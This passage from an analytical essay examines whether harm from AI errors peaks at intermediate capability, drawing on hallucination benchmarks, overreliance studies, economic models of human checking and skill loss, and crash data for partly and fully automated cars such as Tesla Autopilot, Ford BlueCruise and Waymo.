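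Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a rate of 50% in October. The increase does not necessarily mean more errors in total, because a model that answers more questions correctly has fewer left to guess on. To make fewer errors than the older Astra, the newer one would have to leave at least 15% fewer questions without a correct answer.

Earlier figures show no steady trend. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post on arrowtsx.dev, quotes Artificial Analysis's hallucination rates from June of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2. By the autumn, OpenAI's flagship guessed much less, while Anthropic's Opus guessed more. The comparison is rough, because Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the test in October, removing questions that had become too easy and correcting faulty ones. The post attributes the high rates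 to model size, but Fable 5, which it describes as one of the biggest models in the world, guessed about half as often as DeepSeek's model.

The error rates in the table are also far higher than most users will encounter, because the questions are hard by design and a chatbot with web search can look up much of what it hasn't memorized. No one tested whether people would notice the wrong answers, so these figures are evidence about e in the harm identity but not about m.

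Some of the incentives that Kalai and colleagues criticised are changing. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) credits that model's high overall ranking partly to fewer hallucinations. In the current ranking, accuracy on the knowledge test counts for 10 points out of 100 and avoiding hallucination for 5. A model that gets 60% of the questions right, gets 20% wrong and declines 20% would get 8.5 points from this test. If it guessed on half of the questions it declines, and half of those guesses were right, its accuracy would rise to 65%, but its hallucination rate would rise from 50% to 71% and its points would fall to 7.9. On HLE-Diamond, another test in the same ranking, declining still scores no higher than a wrong guess.

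### The same confident words from a weaker model

A higher error rate can easily outweigh any difference in how convincing the errors are. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) measured both error rates and people's reliance on the models. The researchers prompted three models from 2024 to answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages and to say how sure they were. The "overconfidence rate" is the share of wrong answers among those a model worded strongly, such as answers beginning "I am 100% sure it is".

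To measure reliance, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages besides English. Participants saw difficult geography questions, each with only the opening words of an AI's reply, and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. The researchers then multiplied the share of strongly worded openings that people relied on by the model's overconfidence rate to get the "overreliance risk", an estimate of how often someone who sees a confident answer will rely on it and be misled.

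| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on strongly worded answers | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Overreliance risk, GPT-4o | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |
| Overreliance risk, Llama-3.1-70B | 23.6% | 23.4% | 41.1% | 41.9% |
| Overreliance risk, Llama-3.1-8B | 25.2% | 34.2% | 47.5% | 55.0% |

GPT-4o, the most accurate of the three models, averages just over 9% across the four languages, while the smallest Llama model averages 40%. By this measure, a confident answer from the weaker model is about four times as dangerous as one from GPT-4o.

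Participants never learned which model had produced a reply, and Rathi and colleagues applied the same reliance rates to all three, so the gap between models comes entirely from their error rates. The result shows what happens if people trust every confident model equally, but the study did not test whether they do.

The smallest model would mislead people less often than GPT-4o only if they relied on it much less. Even if people had relied on every confident English answer from GPT-4o, it would have misled them 11% of the time, less than half of the smallest model's 25%. If they kept relying on GPT-4o at the measured rate of 66%, they would have to rely on the smallest model less than about 20% of the time for it to mislead them less often. That is possible if the smallest model's errors are obvious, but a multiple-choice answer with a confident phrase attached doesn't make them obvious.

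GPT-4o's confidence was also a better guide to whether its answers were right. Its strongly worded English answers were right 89% of the time, compared with about 81% for its answers in general. For the smallest Llama model, the figures were 62% and 59%. In this respect, the more capable model's errors were easier to avoid, because users had at least a weak clue from its wording.

The measure covers only strongly worded answers, which made up 42% of GPT-4o's English answers in the experiment, so a confident error would have misled people on about 3% of all questions. But models rarely express any degree of confidence unless asked, and people relied on plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones. The risk in ordinary conversation may therefore be higher than the risk from confident wording alone. Hedging did not reliably protect people either. GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, but the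 same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English.

### Poor work that contains no false statement

Question-and-answer tests can only find errors that a marker can compare with an answer key. A model can also leave out something important, and a reader can miss the omission even after checking every sentence. Axios describes a study at the Yale School of Medicine in which first-year students revised their clinical notes with the help of AI drafts. The quality of the students' notes generally held up, but the AI drafts often omitted important details, such as how long a patient had had a symptom. Artificial Analysis found a similar fault in GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about software because it was more likely to leave out key facts.

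*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on work where this sort of failure matters. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave the models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% each. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that they were also close on Epoch's index of benchmark results, at 164 and 166.

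Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the next versions still roughly tied on the benchmark index, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the real work and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. A customer who compared only their benchmark scores would have had no reason to expect this 17-point gap. None of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor's work in analysing a data centre.

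In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. These faults are much harder to spot than a wrong date. A research plan built on an old idea may read well and contain no false sentences, and only someone who knows the field will recognise that the idea isn't new. As models take on harder work, fewer of the people who receive it will be able to judge it. This may be a better reason than the models' prose to expect m to rise with capability.

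Epoch's graders caught the faults, but they were checking by hand, and looking for problems in the kind of work they do themselves. The tasks came from a single organisation, and no ordinary clients judged the same output, so the size of the difference in m is unknown. Using another AI system as the judge may not solve the problem, because the models also preferred their own output to better work by people.

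## When harm is greatest at intermediate capability

As a system becomes more reliable, people check it less and some of its remaining errors become harder to spot. Whether a middling system is the most harmful depends on whether these changes outpace the fall in the error rate.

### The condition for a peak

In the harm identity, H = N × u × e × m × s, the change in total harm depends on the proportion by which each factor changes. If a new version halves the error rate e, total harm rises only if the product of the other four factors more than doubles. In the example of three invented systems, the step from the plainly weak system to the partly competent one multiplied use by 12 and the missed-error share by 3.5 but divided the error rate by only 4, so missed errors rose more than tenfold. The step to the strong system roughly doubled the product of use and missed-error share but divided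 the error rate by 10, so missed errors fell by almost four-fifths.

For small improvements, proportional changes add up. Let g(u) be the proportional growth of u for a small increase in capability, and likewise for the other factors. With the number of eligible decisions N held constant, harm rises with capability as long as

g(u) + g(m) + g(s) > −g(e)

For total harm to rise with capability, use, the share of errors missed, and the harm per error must together grow faster, in proportion, than the error rate falls. Total harm peaks where the two rates are equal, if the combined growth was faster than the fall in errors before that point and is slower after it.

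The eventual fall in harm is often easier to explain than the rise, because u and m are shares and can't exceed 1. If people use a system for 60% of decisions and miss 70% of its errors, the product of u and m is 0.42, which can grow by a factor of about 2.4 at most. Once the error rate has fallen by more than that factor, harm must be lower than before, unless there are more decisions or each error does more harm. The rise requires people to start out using the system little or catching most of its errors, because otherwise u and m have little room to grow.

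### A person who checks only when unsure

In the model behind Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters, harm can rise and then fall as AI improves. Its central theorem is that more precise AI can make the joint decisions of the person and the AI less accurate.

In the model, a job candidate is either good or bad, and a machine gives each candidate a score x between 0 and 1. Good candidates' scores follow the density a·x^(a−1) and bad candidates' scores follow a·(1−x)^(a−1), where a is the machine's precision. At a = 1, all scores are equally likely for both kinds of candidate, so the score is useless. As a grows, good candidates' scores concentrate near 1 and bad candidates' scores near 0.

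The recruiter uses the score to work out the probability that the candidate is good, and can then act on it or make an effort to find out for certain. A right decision is worth 1, and making the effort subtracts C. The effort is worthwhile only if the chance of being wrong without it is greater than C, so the recruiter checks when the probability that the candidate is good lies between C and 1 − C.

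The proof shows that errors occur at intermediate precision but not at either extreme. At precision a = 1, the recruiter checks every candidate and is always right. As a becomes very large, the machine is always right. In between, some scores are extreme enough that the recruiter doesn't check, and a few of those scores are misleading.

Suppose half of the candidates are good and C is 0.1. The recruiter stops checking once the odds reach 9 to 1, at a score t where t/(1−t) = 9^(1/(a−1)). A bad candidate scores above t with probability (1−t)^a, and a good one scores below 1−t with the same probability, so the joint error rate is (1−t)^a. The machine alone would be wrong with probability 0.5^a.

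| Precision (a) | Machine's own error rate | Share of candidates checked | Share of machine's errors missed | Joint error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 80% | 4% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 41% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 10% | 21% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 27% | 0.03% |

The joint error rate peaks at about 1.6% when a is about 2.8, where the machine alone is right about 86% of the time. Between a = 2 and a = 3, the machine's error rate halves but the share of its errors that are missed triples, so more errors get through. Between a = 3 and a = 5, the error rate falls by three-quarters while the missed share rises by only two-thirds, so fewer get through. The peak also depends on the cost of checking, C. If C were 0.2, the peak would come at about 80% accuracy, with a joint error rate of 4.4%.

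In this model, the recruiter knows exactly how precise the machine is, so harm can peak at intermediate capability without fluent prose or misplaced trust. The recruiter also benefits from every improvement in the table. If each check counts as 0.1 and each error as 1, the average loss per candidate falls from 0.10 at a = 1 to 0.09, 0.056 and then 0.016 at a = 5. For the recruiter, the saved effort outweighs the extra errors, which become a problem mainly if they harm somebody else more.

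### If checking is imperfect

The theorem assumes that a person who makes the effort is always right. Under this assumption, an unaided recruiter makes no mistakes, and a machine can only save effort or add errors. Real checkers are less reliable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people oversaw an AI coding agent. They were confident but missed silent defects because their generic checks could not reveal them.

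Suppose instead that effort leads to the right decision 90% of the time and still lowers the recruiter's payoff by 0.1. Effort is then worthwhile only when the recruiter is less than 80% sure. The joint error rate rises from 10% with a useless machine to a peak of about 10.5% when the machine is right about 68% of the time, a smaller rise than before. It falls back to 10% when the machine is right 75% of the time, and to 6.3% at 87.5%, close to where errors peaked in the original example.

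Dell'Acqua accepts that it would be more realistic to assume people can err even when they make an effort, but argues that the tension between accuracy and effort would remain. As the machine becomes more precise, joint accuracy would follow a J instead of a U, dipping at first and then rising above its starting point. The calculation confirms this, but the dip is too shallow to matter much in practice. The theorem's warning therefore applies to people who are nearly perfect without AI.

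### When people overrate the system

In the same model, misplaced trust can triple the joint error rate. Suppose again that the recruiter's checks are perfect, but a machine with a precision of 3 sounds so expert that the recruiter believes its precision is 5. The recruiter then accepts the machine's judgment at less extreme scores without checking, and the joint error rate rises from 1.6% to 4.9%.

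But if every machine sounds as if its precision is 5, the joint error rate is 37% at a = 1, 13% at a = 2, 4.9% at a = 3 and 0.7% at a = 5. The weakest machine has the highest error rate, so there is no peak at intermediate capability. Misplaced trust produces a peak only if people overrate middling systems more than weak ones, for example because the weakness of weak systems is easy to notice.

In *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) analyse a model in which harm is greatest at intermediate capability. A worker with a fixed number of hours sets up each project, lets an AI attempt it, and then reviews and corrects the result. More review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker knows the AI's size but may overestimate how much that size improves the chance of success, so the worker's error can grow as the AI gets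 larger.

They prove that if the worker judges the AI accurately, the number of successful projects never falls as the AI becomes more capable. If the worker overrates the AI enough, the number falls over part of the middle range of capability and can drop below what the worker would achieve alone.

Suppose a worker has 100 hours, each project takes two hours to set up, and an hour of review corrects 63% of the AI's failures. These numbers are invented. The worker chooses the amount of review that seems likely to produce the most successes.

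| AI's own success rate | Worker's estimate of it | Projects | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 28.5 | 22.2 | 6.3 |
| 42% | 42% | 36.0 | 26.5 | 9.5 |
| 42% | 67% | 50.0 | 21.1 | 28.9 |
| 67% | 67% | 50.0 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 90% | 90% | 50.0 | 45.0 | 5.0 |

The worker who mistakes the 42% system for a 67% one stops reviewing altogether and has fewer successes than without AI. Overrating the 90% system would do no damage, because skipping the review is already the best choice with that system.

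The last column matters more for harm. Even when the worker judges the AI perfectly, failures rise from 6.3 without AI to 16.7 with the 67% system, then fall to 5 with the 90% system. In Qi and Wang's model, a failed project only wastes time, so a sensible worker accepts more failures to get more successes. If each failure injured a customer, the 67% system would do the most harm while appearing to improve productivity.

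### Paying people to check

An employer can try to pay for careful checking, but this becomes more expensive as the AI improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative.

Suppose a reviewer earns a bonus for every output that turns out to be right. Checking an output takes effort that the reviewer values at $2, and it catches any error. If the AI is wrong with probability p, checking raises the chance of earning the bonus by p, so the bonus must be at least $2/p to make checking worthwhile. That is $20 if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, $200 if it is wrong 1% of the time and $2,000 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. The reviewer earns most of this money for outputs that would have been right without checking.

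This can produce a sharp peak in harm. Suppose each missed error costs the organisation $500, so a check is worth $500 × p. When the AI is wrong 7% of the time, a check is worth $35 and the bonus is about $29, so the organisation pays and no errors get through. At 6%, a check is worth $30 and the bonus is about $33, so the organisation stops paying and 6% of its outputs go out with errors. A slight improvement in the AI therefore raises the number of missed errors from zero to its maximum, and only further improvement lowers it. Even at an error rate of 1%, a check would still prevent $5 of damage for $2 of effort.

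The example assumes that the reviewer cares only about the bonus and that the organisation can't impose fines. A professional who would lose a well-paid job over one missed error may need no bonus at all. But a more complicated bonus wouldn't fully solve the problem. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that under any scheme based only on the accuracy of the final output, the pay needed to sustain effort grows without limit as p approaches zero. For simple schemes like the one above, it grows at least in proportion to 1/p. For the most general schemes, if the reviewer values each extra dollar equally, they prove only that it grows at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p, which is much slower.

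Yin, Su and Li's solution is to pay reviewers for catching planted errors. If the organisation plants an error in 5% of outputs and pays $40 for each one the reviewer corrects, the reviewer earns an average of $2 per output checked. The organisation pays the same average however reliable the AI is. To make the planted errors hard to recognise, they suggest imitating the AI's natural mistakes or reusing its past errors.

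The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative recommends AI that is predictably good at some tasks and predictably bad at others. If an AI were wrong 1% of the time and all its errors fell in a known tenth of its outputs, it would be wrong 10% of the time there, and the organisation could offer a $20 bonus on those outputs alone. Some organisations may instead prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* describes a related model by Susan Athey, in which the best design may be an AI whose results people dislike, because they then make an effort to influence the decision.

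### Keeping enough skill to take over

People also have to do the work themselves when a system fails, and a reliable system gives them less practice. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that chooses how actively to involve a worker in tasks that an AI usually does better. This level of involvement, called engagement (h), runs from 0 to 1. The AI fails with probability π, leaving the worker to do the task alone.

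Engaged workers learn in proportion to φ × h × π, because the model assumes that they learn from the AI's failures. Disengaged workers forget in proportion to γ × (1 − h). The constants φ and γ are the speeds of learning and forgetting. Skill stays level when the two amounts are equal, which requires

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

If people learn and forget at the same speed, the required engagement is 67% when the AI fails half of the time, 91% when it fails 10% of the time and 99% when it fails 1% of the time. Meanwhile, the firm has less reason to provide it, since a worker who rarely has to take over is less valuable as a fallback. (Competition for staff may counteract this, because Singh and colleagues also show that firms may keep workers engaged to attract people who want to build their skills.)

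In *The Institutional Window*, Bauer (2026) puts illustrative numbers into the formula. If AI fails on 30% of software tasks and 10% of radiology tasks, programmers would need to be engaged in about 75% of their work and radiologists in 92% of theirs. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that people learn only from failures. If people learned half as much from checking a correct output as from dealing with a failure, the figure for radiologists would drop to 67%.

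There is some evidence that doctors lose skill in this way. Singh and colleagues cite a study of experienced endoscopists. After they became used to AI assistance, the share of unassisted examinations in which they found an adenoma, a bowel growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Bauer notes that other researchers dispute whether the AI caused the drop.

Lost skill can make harm peak at intermediate capability, though the peak is often modest. Suppose an AI fails on 10% of tasks and the worker handles 80% of those failures properly, so 2 tasks in 100 go wrong. If a better AI fails on 5% but the worker now handles only half of the failures, 2.5 in 100 go wrong. If the next AI fails on 1% and the worker has forgotten everything, 1 in 100 goes wrong. A worker who starts out mishandling a fifth of failures can get at most five times worse, but one who starts out mishandling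 1% could get 100 times worse. The danger is therefore greatest, as in Dell'Acqua's model, where people were excellent to begin with.

### More output than anyone can check

So far, the number of decisions, N, has been constant, but AI can also increase it. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because developers use AI. The agency also makes half as many errors per application. Harmful approvals still rise by half (3 × 0.5 = 1.5), even though nobody has become complacent.

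Japan's patent office had an increase of this size in December 2025, when it received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month. Trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. At that volume, examiners would have to cut their error rate by 63% to keep the number of wrongly granted patents constant.

Extra volume can also raise the share of errors that are missed. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an organisation whose software automatically checks 20% of its outputs and whose staff have time to check half of the rest, for a total of 60%. If the number of outputs doubles, the staff have time for only a quarter of the rest, and the total falls to 40%. If the error rate halves at the same time, the number of errors stays the same, but the unchecked share rises from 40% to 60%, so 50% more errors get through.

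These calculations count only errors. Tripling the number of applications may also triple the number of useful products, and the harm per application has still fallen by half. The volume argument is therefore strongest where society can tolerate only a limited number of failures, regardless of how many good products are approved.

Growth in volume may also never produce a peak in harm, because the number of applications, N, has no ceiling. If N doubled every time the error rate halved, harm would stay level indefinitely. Naito argues that hiring can't keep up with this growth. If the work of reviewing grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers is enough for only 2.6 years. Limiting how much each person can submit works better. In 2026 the preprint server arXiv introduced such a limit, of two papers a month. The argument is theoretical, and applies to institutions that anyone can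 send work to, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. A hospital that uses AI to diagnose its own patients doesn't face the same growth in volume.

### What removes the peak

A well-calibrated system could pass its doubtful cases to a person, but calibration alone does not stop errors from peaking at intermediate capability. Dell'Acqua's machine is perfectly calibrated, and errors still peak because the recruiter accepts 90% certainty as the threshold for not checking. If the recruiter had to check every case below 99%, the joint error rate would never exceed about 0.1%, compared with 1.6%. The recruiter would also have more work, checking 75% of candidates instead of 41% at a precision of 3. An organisation could also set the threshold separately for each system, so that the expected rate of missed errors stays below a fixed limit whatever the system's capability. The threshold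 should reflect the interests of whoever suffers from the errors, who may be neither the recruiter nor the employer.

How much of a system's work people must review depends on how well its confidence picks out its errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make each 76% reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

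Restricting a system to suitable tasks keeps its use (u) from growing before its error rate (e) has fallen. Suppose the invented partly competent system's 10% overall error rate was 4% on half of its 600 decisions and 16% on the other half. If people used it only for the easier half and still missed 70% of its errors, about 8 errors would get through. Unaided people, who err 5% of the time, would have made 15 errors on the same decisions. When people used the system for all 600 decisions, it added 12 errors. If an organisation approves a system only for tasks on which e × m (its error rate times the share of its errors that people miss) is below the human error rate, the system can't increase net harm at any level of capability, as long as the organisation's estimates are right and people don't start using the system for other tasks. Gross harm could still rise as the organisation approves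 more tasks.

Growing stakes can remove the peak in the opposite way, by keeping harm from ever falling. Unlike use and the share of errors that people miss, the loss from an error has no upper limit. An assistant that drafts payment instructions might cause a $1,000 loss when someone misses a mistake, while one that a bank trusts to send the payments might cause a $100,000 loss. If the second assistant makes a tenth as many mistakes and people miss the same share of them, it does ten times as much harm.

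## Crashes with partly and fully automated driving

Invented numbers can only show how harm might peak at intermediate capability. Driving is one of the better places to check whether it does, because cars do the same task with very different amounts of automation, and mileage records exist for many of them. In the harm identity, miles driven replace N × u, and crashes per mile roughly measure e × m, the rate of mistakes that neither the car nor its driver corrects in time.

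### Levels of automation

The simplest systems warn the driver or brake in an emergency and otherwise leave the driving alone. Partial automation steers and controls speed continuously, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. This is Level 2 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering association, and it includes Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise. At Level 3, the driver can stop watching in some conditions but must take over when the car asks. Level 4 cars, such as Waymo's robotaxis, drive themselves without supervision, though only in certain places and conditions. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that Level 3 cars are very rare and that Level 5 cars, which would drive themselves anywhere, do not yet exist. (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation that US car insurers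 fund.)

If harm per mile is highest at intermediate levels of automation, cars at Level 2 or 3 should crash more often than both ordinary cars and driverless ones.

### Google's test of driver takeover

Google worried about the middle levels early on. Around 2012, its self-driving project, which later became Waymo, planned to sell a car that would drive itself on highways and sound an alert when the driver had to take over. Google employees tested it in 2013. John Krafcik, speaking later as Waymo's chief executive, said the testers could take their hands off the wheel but had to pay attention at all times. A camera would film them, and anyone who broke the rules would lose the car (Crider, 2020).

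The videos showed one man texting, another driver asleep and a woman curling her eyelashes. Some of this happened at up to 56 mph, according to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017). Krafcik said drivers find it hard to take over "because they have lost contextual awareness" (quoted in CleanTechnica, 2017). Google ended the project after a few weeks and turned to cars that would need no driver.

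The testers behaved like this even though they knew they were on camera. But Krafcik gave no figures for how many of them stopped watching or for how long, and there are no crashes in the accounts. By 2017, when he showed the videos to reporters, Waymo's business also depended on the idea that a car should not need a driver.

### Emergency braking and partial automation

Emergency braking prevents crashes. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system*, compared police-reported crashes per mile among Nissan Rogues with different equipment. On highways, those with emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often as those without it. Cicchino then tested whether partial automation on Nissans and BMWs prevented more crashes than emergency braking or lane-departure prevention alone.

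In the table, a rate ratio of 0.74 means 26% fewer crashes per mile, and the range is the 95% confidence interval.

| Comparison | Crashes counted | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, emergency braking against none | Rear-end, highways | 0.51 (0.36–0.71) |
| Nissan, partial automation against emergency braking alone | Rear-end, highways | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) |
| Same | Rear-end, roads with limits up to 35 mph | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
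| Nissan, partial automation against lane-departure prevention alone | Lane departure, highways | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) |
| Same | Lane departure, roads with limits up to 35 mph | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, partial automation against lane-departure prevention alone | Lane departure, highways | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) |

Something other than partial automation probably explains the Nissans' better results on highways, because the same cars did at least as well on slow roads, where drivers seldom use the system. Cars with partial automation may have had better headlights, since their advantage in lane departures was largest in the dark. The people who paid extra for the system may also have driven more carefully.

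Insurance claims show a similar pattern. Cicchino cites analyses in which emergency braking reduced claims for damage to other people's property by 8% on the Nissans and 13% on the BMWs. BMWs that also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, had 25% fewer claims, but those cars also had a better version of emergency braking. Adding partial automation did not reduce claims further for either maker.

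All of these studies compare cars that have the system with cars that don't, whether or not anyone had switched it on. "No measurable benefit" is therefore a fair summary for the cars, but the studies provide very little evidence about what happens while the automation is driving. In a field test of Volvo's system that Cicchino describes, drivers used it for an average of 8% to 20% of their highway miles, depending on the version. Suppose BMW owners used theirs for 20%, and those miles would otherwise have been as risky as the rest. If the system multiplies the crash rate by r while it is on, the rate ratio for the whole car is 0.8 + 0.2r. The top of the BMW interval, 1.17, gives an r of about 1.85, so the result is consistent with crashes being 85% more frequent with the system on. The bottom of the interval, 0.68, is below 0.8, the ratio if the system prevented every crash while it was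 on.

### When drivers stop watching

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot, Tesla's partial driving automation, had allegedly been in use (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). It set aside 377, mostly because another vehicle was at fault or the evidence was unclear. In 211 others, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. Fourteen people died in those 211 crashes.

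For 109 of these crashes, NHTSA could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 with ten seconds or more. In 82% of the 135 crashes with records of the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had satisfied Autopilot's checks on their attention.

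In another 55 crashes, the driver seems to have turned off the automatic steering by accident, usually by moving the wheel, while the car kept controlling its speed. Most of these cars crashed within five seconds. The driver was not steering, apparently believing that the car still was.

NHTSA put much of the blame on Tesla's design, which combined weak checks on attention with few limits on where people could use the system. Autopilot switched off when drivers corrected the steering by hand, which discouraged them from staying involved in the driving. NHTSA also thought that the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to trust the system too much, whereas competitors used words like "assist". In December 2023, Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot to strengthen the controls.

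Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and uses a camera to check where they are looking. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes in 2024 that killed three people. In one, in San Antonio, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane. The car ahead of the Ford had just swerved around the Honda. Neither the Ford nor its driver, who was distracted by the car's screen, braked or steered before the impact. The driver had kept glancing briefly at the road, and each glance reset the timer for the distraction alert.

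Overreliance on BlueCruise contributed to the Philadelphia crash, but the driver had also been drinking, was probably using a phone and was going 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. A drunk driver might well have crashed without BlueCruise.

Associated Press' *Citing PA crash, federal safety regulators say hands-free driving doesn't improve safety* (2026) reports that Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said hands-free systems are convenient but do not improve safety, because people who use them often pay less attention. That is a plausible reading of the evidence, but the investigations can't establish it, because a driver who notices a hazard and brakes in time leaves no crash to investigate. For the same reason, the share of drivers who braked late or not at all, 82%, is not an estimate of m. The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla learned mainly of those that set off an airbag or a similar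 device, while only 18% of police-reported crashes involve an airbag. The NTSB concluded that the federal database of crashes with partial automation is probably incomplete too.

### Driverless cars

Waymo is the only driverless company that publishes enough mileage for a good comparison with human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by IIHS researchers, covers about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. It compares Waymo crashes serious enough for an ordinary person to report with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways.

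| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Hitting the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
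| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Causing a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |

Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The reduction was largest in crashes that a car can most easily avoid by itself, such as running into the vehicle ahead, and smaller in crashes where another driver hit the Waymo car from behind. There were only three crashes with cyclists, too few to tell whether Waymo did better or worse than human drivers.

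The result was weaker in San Francisco (35% fewer crashes) than in Phoenix (76% fewer), and Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in Phoenix than people did. This difference in mileage has little effect on the overall result. If Waymo's cars had crashed at the human rate in each city, they would have had about 192 crashes. They had 64, which is 67% fewer.

Waymo's own comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries, 82% fewer in which any airbag deployed and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The last figure is based on about three crashes where Waymo expected 58 at the human rate, so the true reduction could plausibly be from 85% to 99%. Waymo also counted nine injury crashes with cyclists where it expected 65, which makes the uncertain cyclist result in the smaller study less worrying. An earlier, peer-reviewed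 version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million miles and found no significant increase in any of 11 types of crash.

Removing the driver does not by itself make a car safe. Cruise, a rival of Waymo, also ran driverless cars in San Francisco until October 2023, when it withdrew them after one dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found that Cruise's cars crashed considerably more often per mile than human ride-hail drivers there, while Waymo's crashed less often. The comparison used only about a million Waymo miles and three-quarters of a million Cruise miles.

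### How the choice of comparison changes the result

Differences in road type can make a driving system look much safer than it is. Cicchino notes that US interstates accounted for 26% of miles driven in 2021 but only 10% of crashes, so they had about a third as many crashes per mile as other roads. A system used only on interstates would therefore appear to prevent two-thirds of crashes even if it did nothing. Tesla's published crash rates with and without Autopilot had this problem. When Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, adjusted them for freeway driving, the gap shrank.

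Reporting rules make driverless cars look worse in comparisons with human drivers. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact, while people fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues kept 372 reports involving driverless Waymo cars, or about 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate. They read each report and judged only 64 crashes serious enough to count.

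Such judgements are subjective, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. Waymo's cars would have had about 203 crashes at the overall human rate. Waymo's total would reach that number only if the researchers had wrongly rejected 139 of the other 308 crashes. Across all companies, the police were involved in 16% of the crashes the researchers rejected. Adding back 16% of Waymo's rejected crashes would bring its total to about 113, still 44% below the human rate.

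Waymo's own choice of benchmark makes a bigger difference. It estimates that human drivers in San Francisco would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put the figure at 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive. Teoh and colleagues include quieter places around the city, such as Oakland's suburbs, and make no correction. Waymo's reasons are sensible, but the size of its claimed advantage depends on them. Its reported rate there is 0.67, which is 90% below its own benchmark and 47% below the IIHS one. (The second comparison is harsh on Waymo, because its count includes injuries that people would not have reported.)

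The age of the vehicles matters less. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general and 90% fewer than for people driving the latest cars. Empty cars matter more for injuries, because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt.

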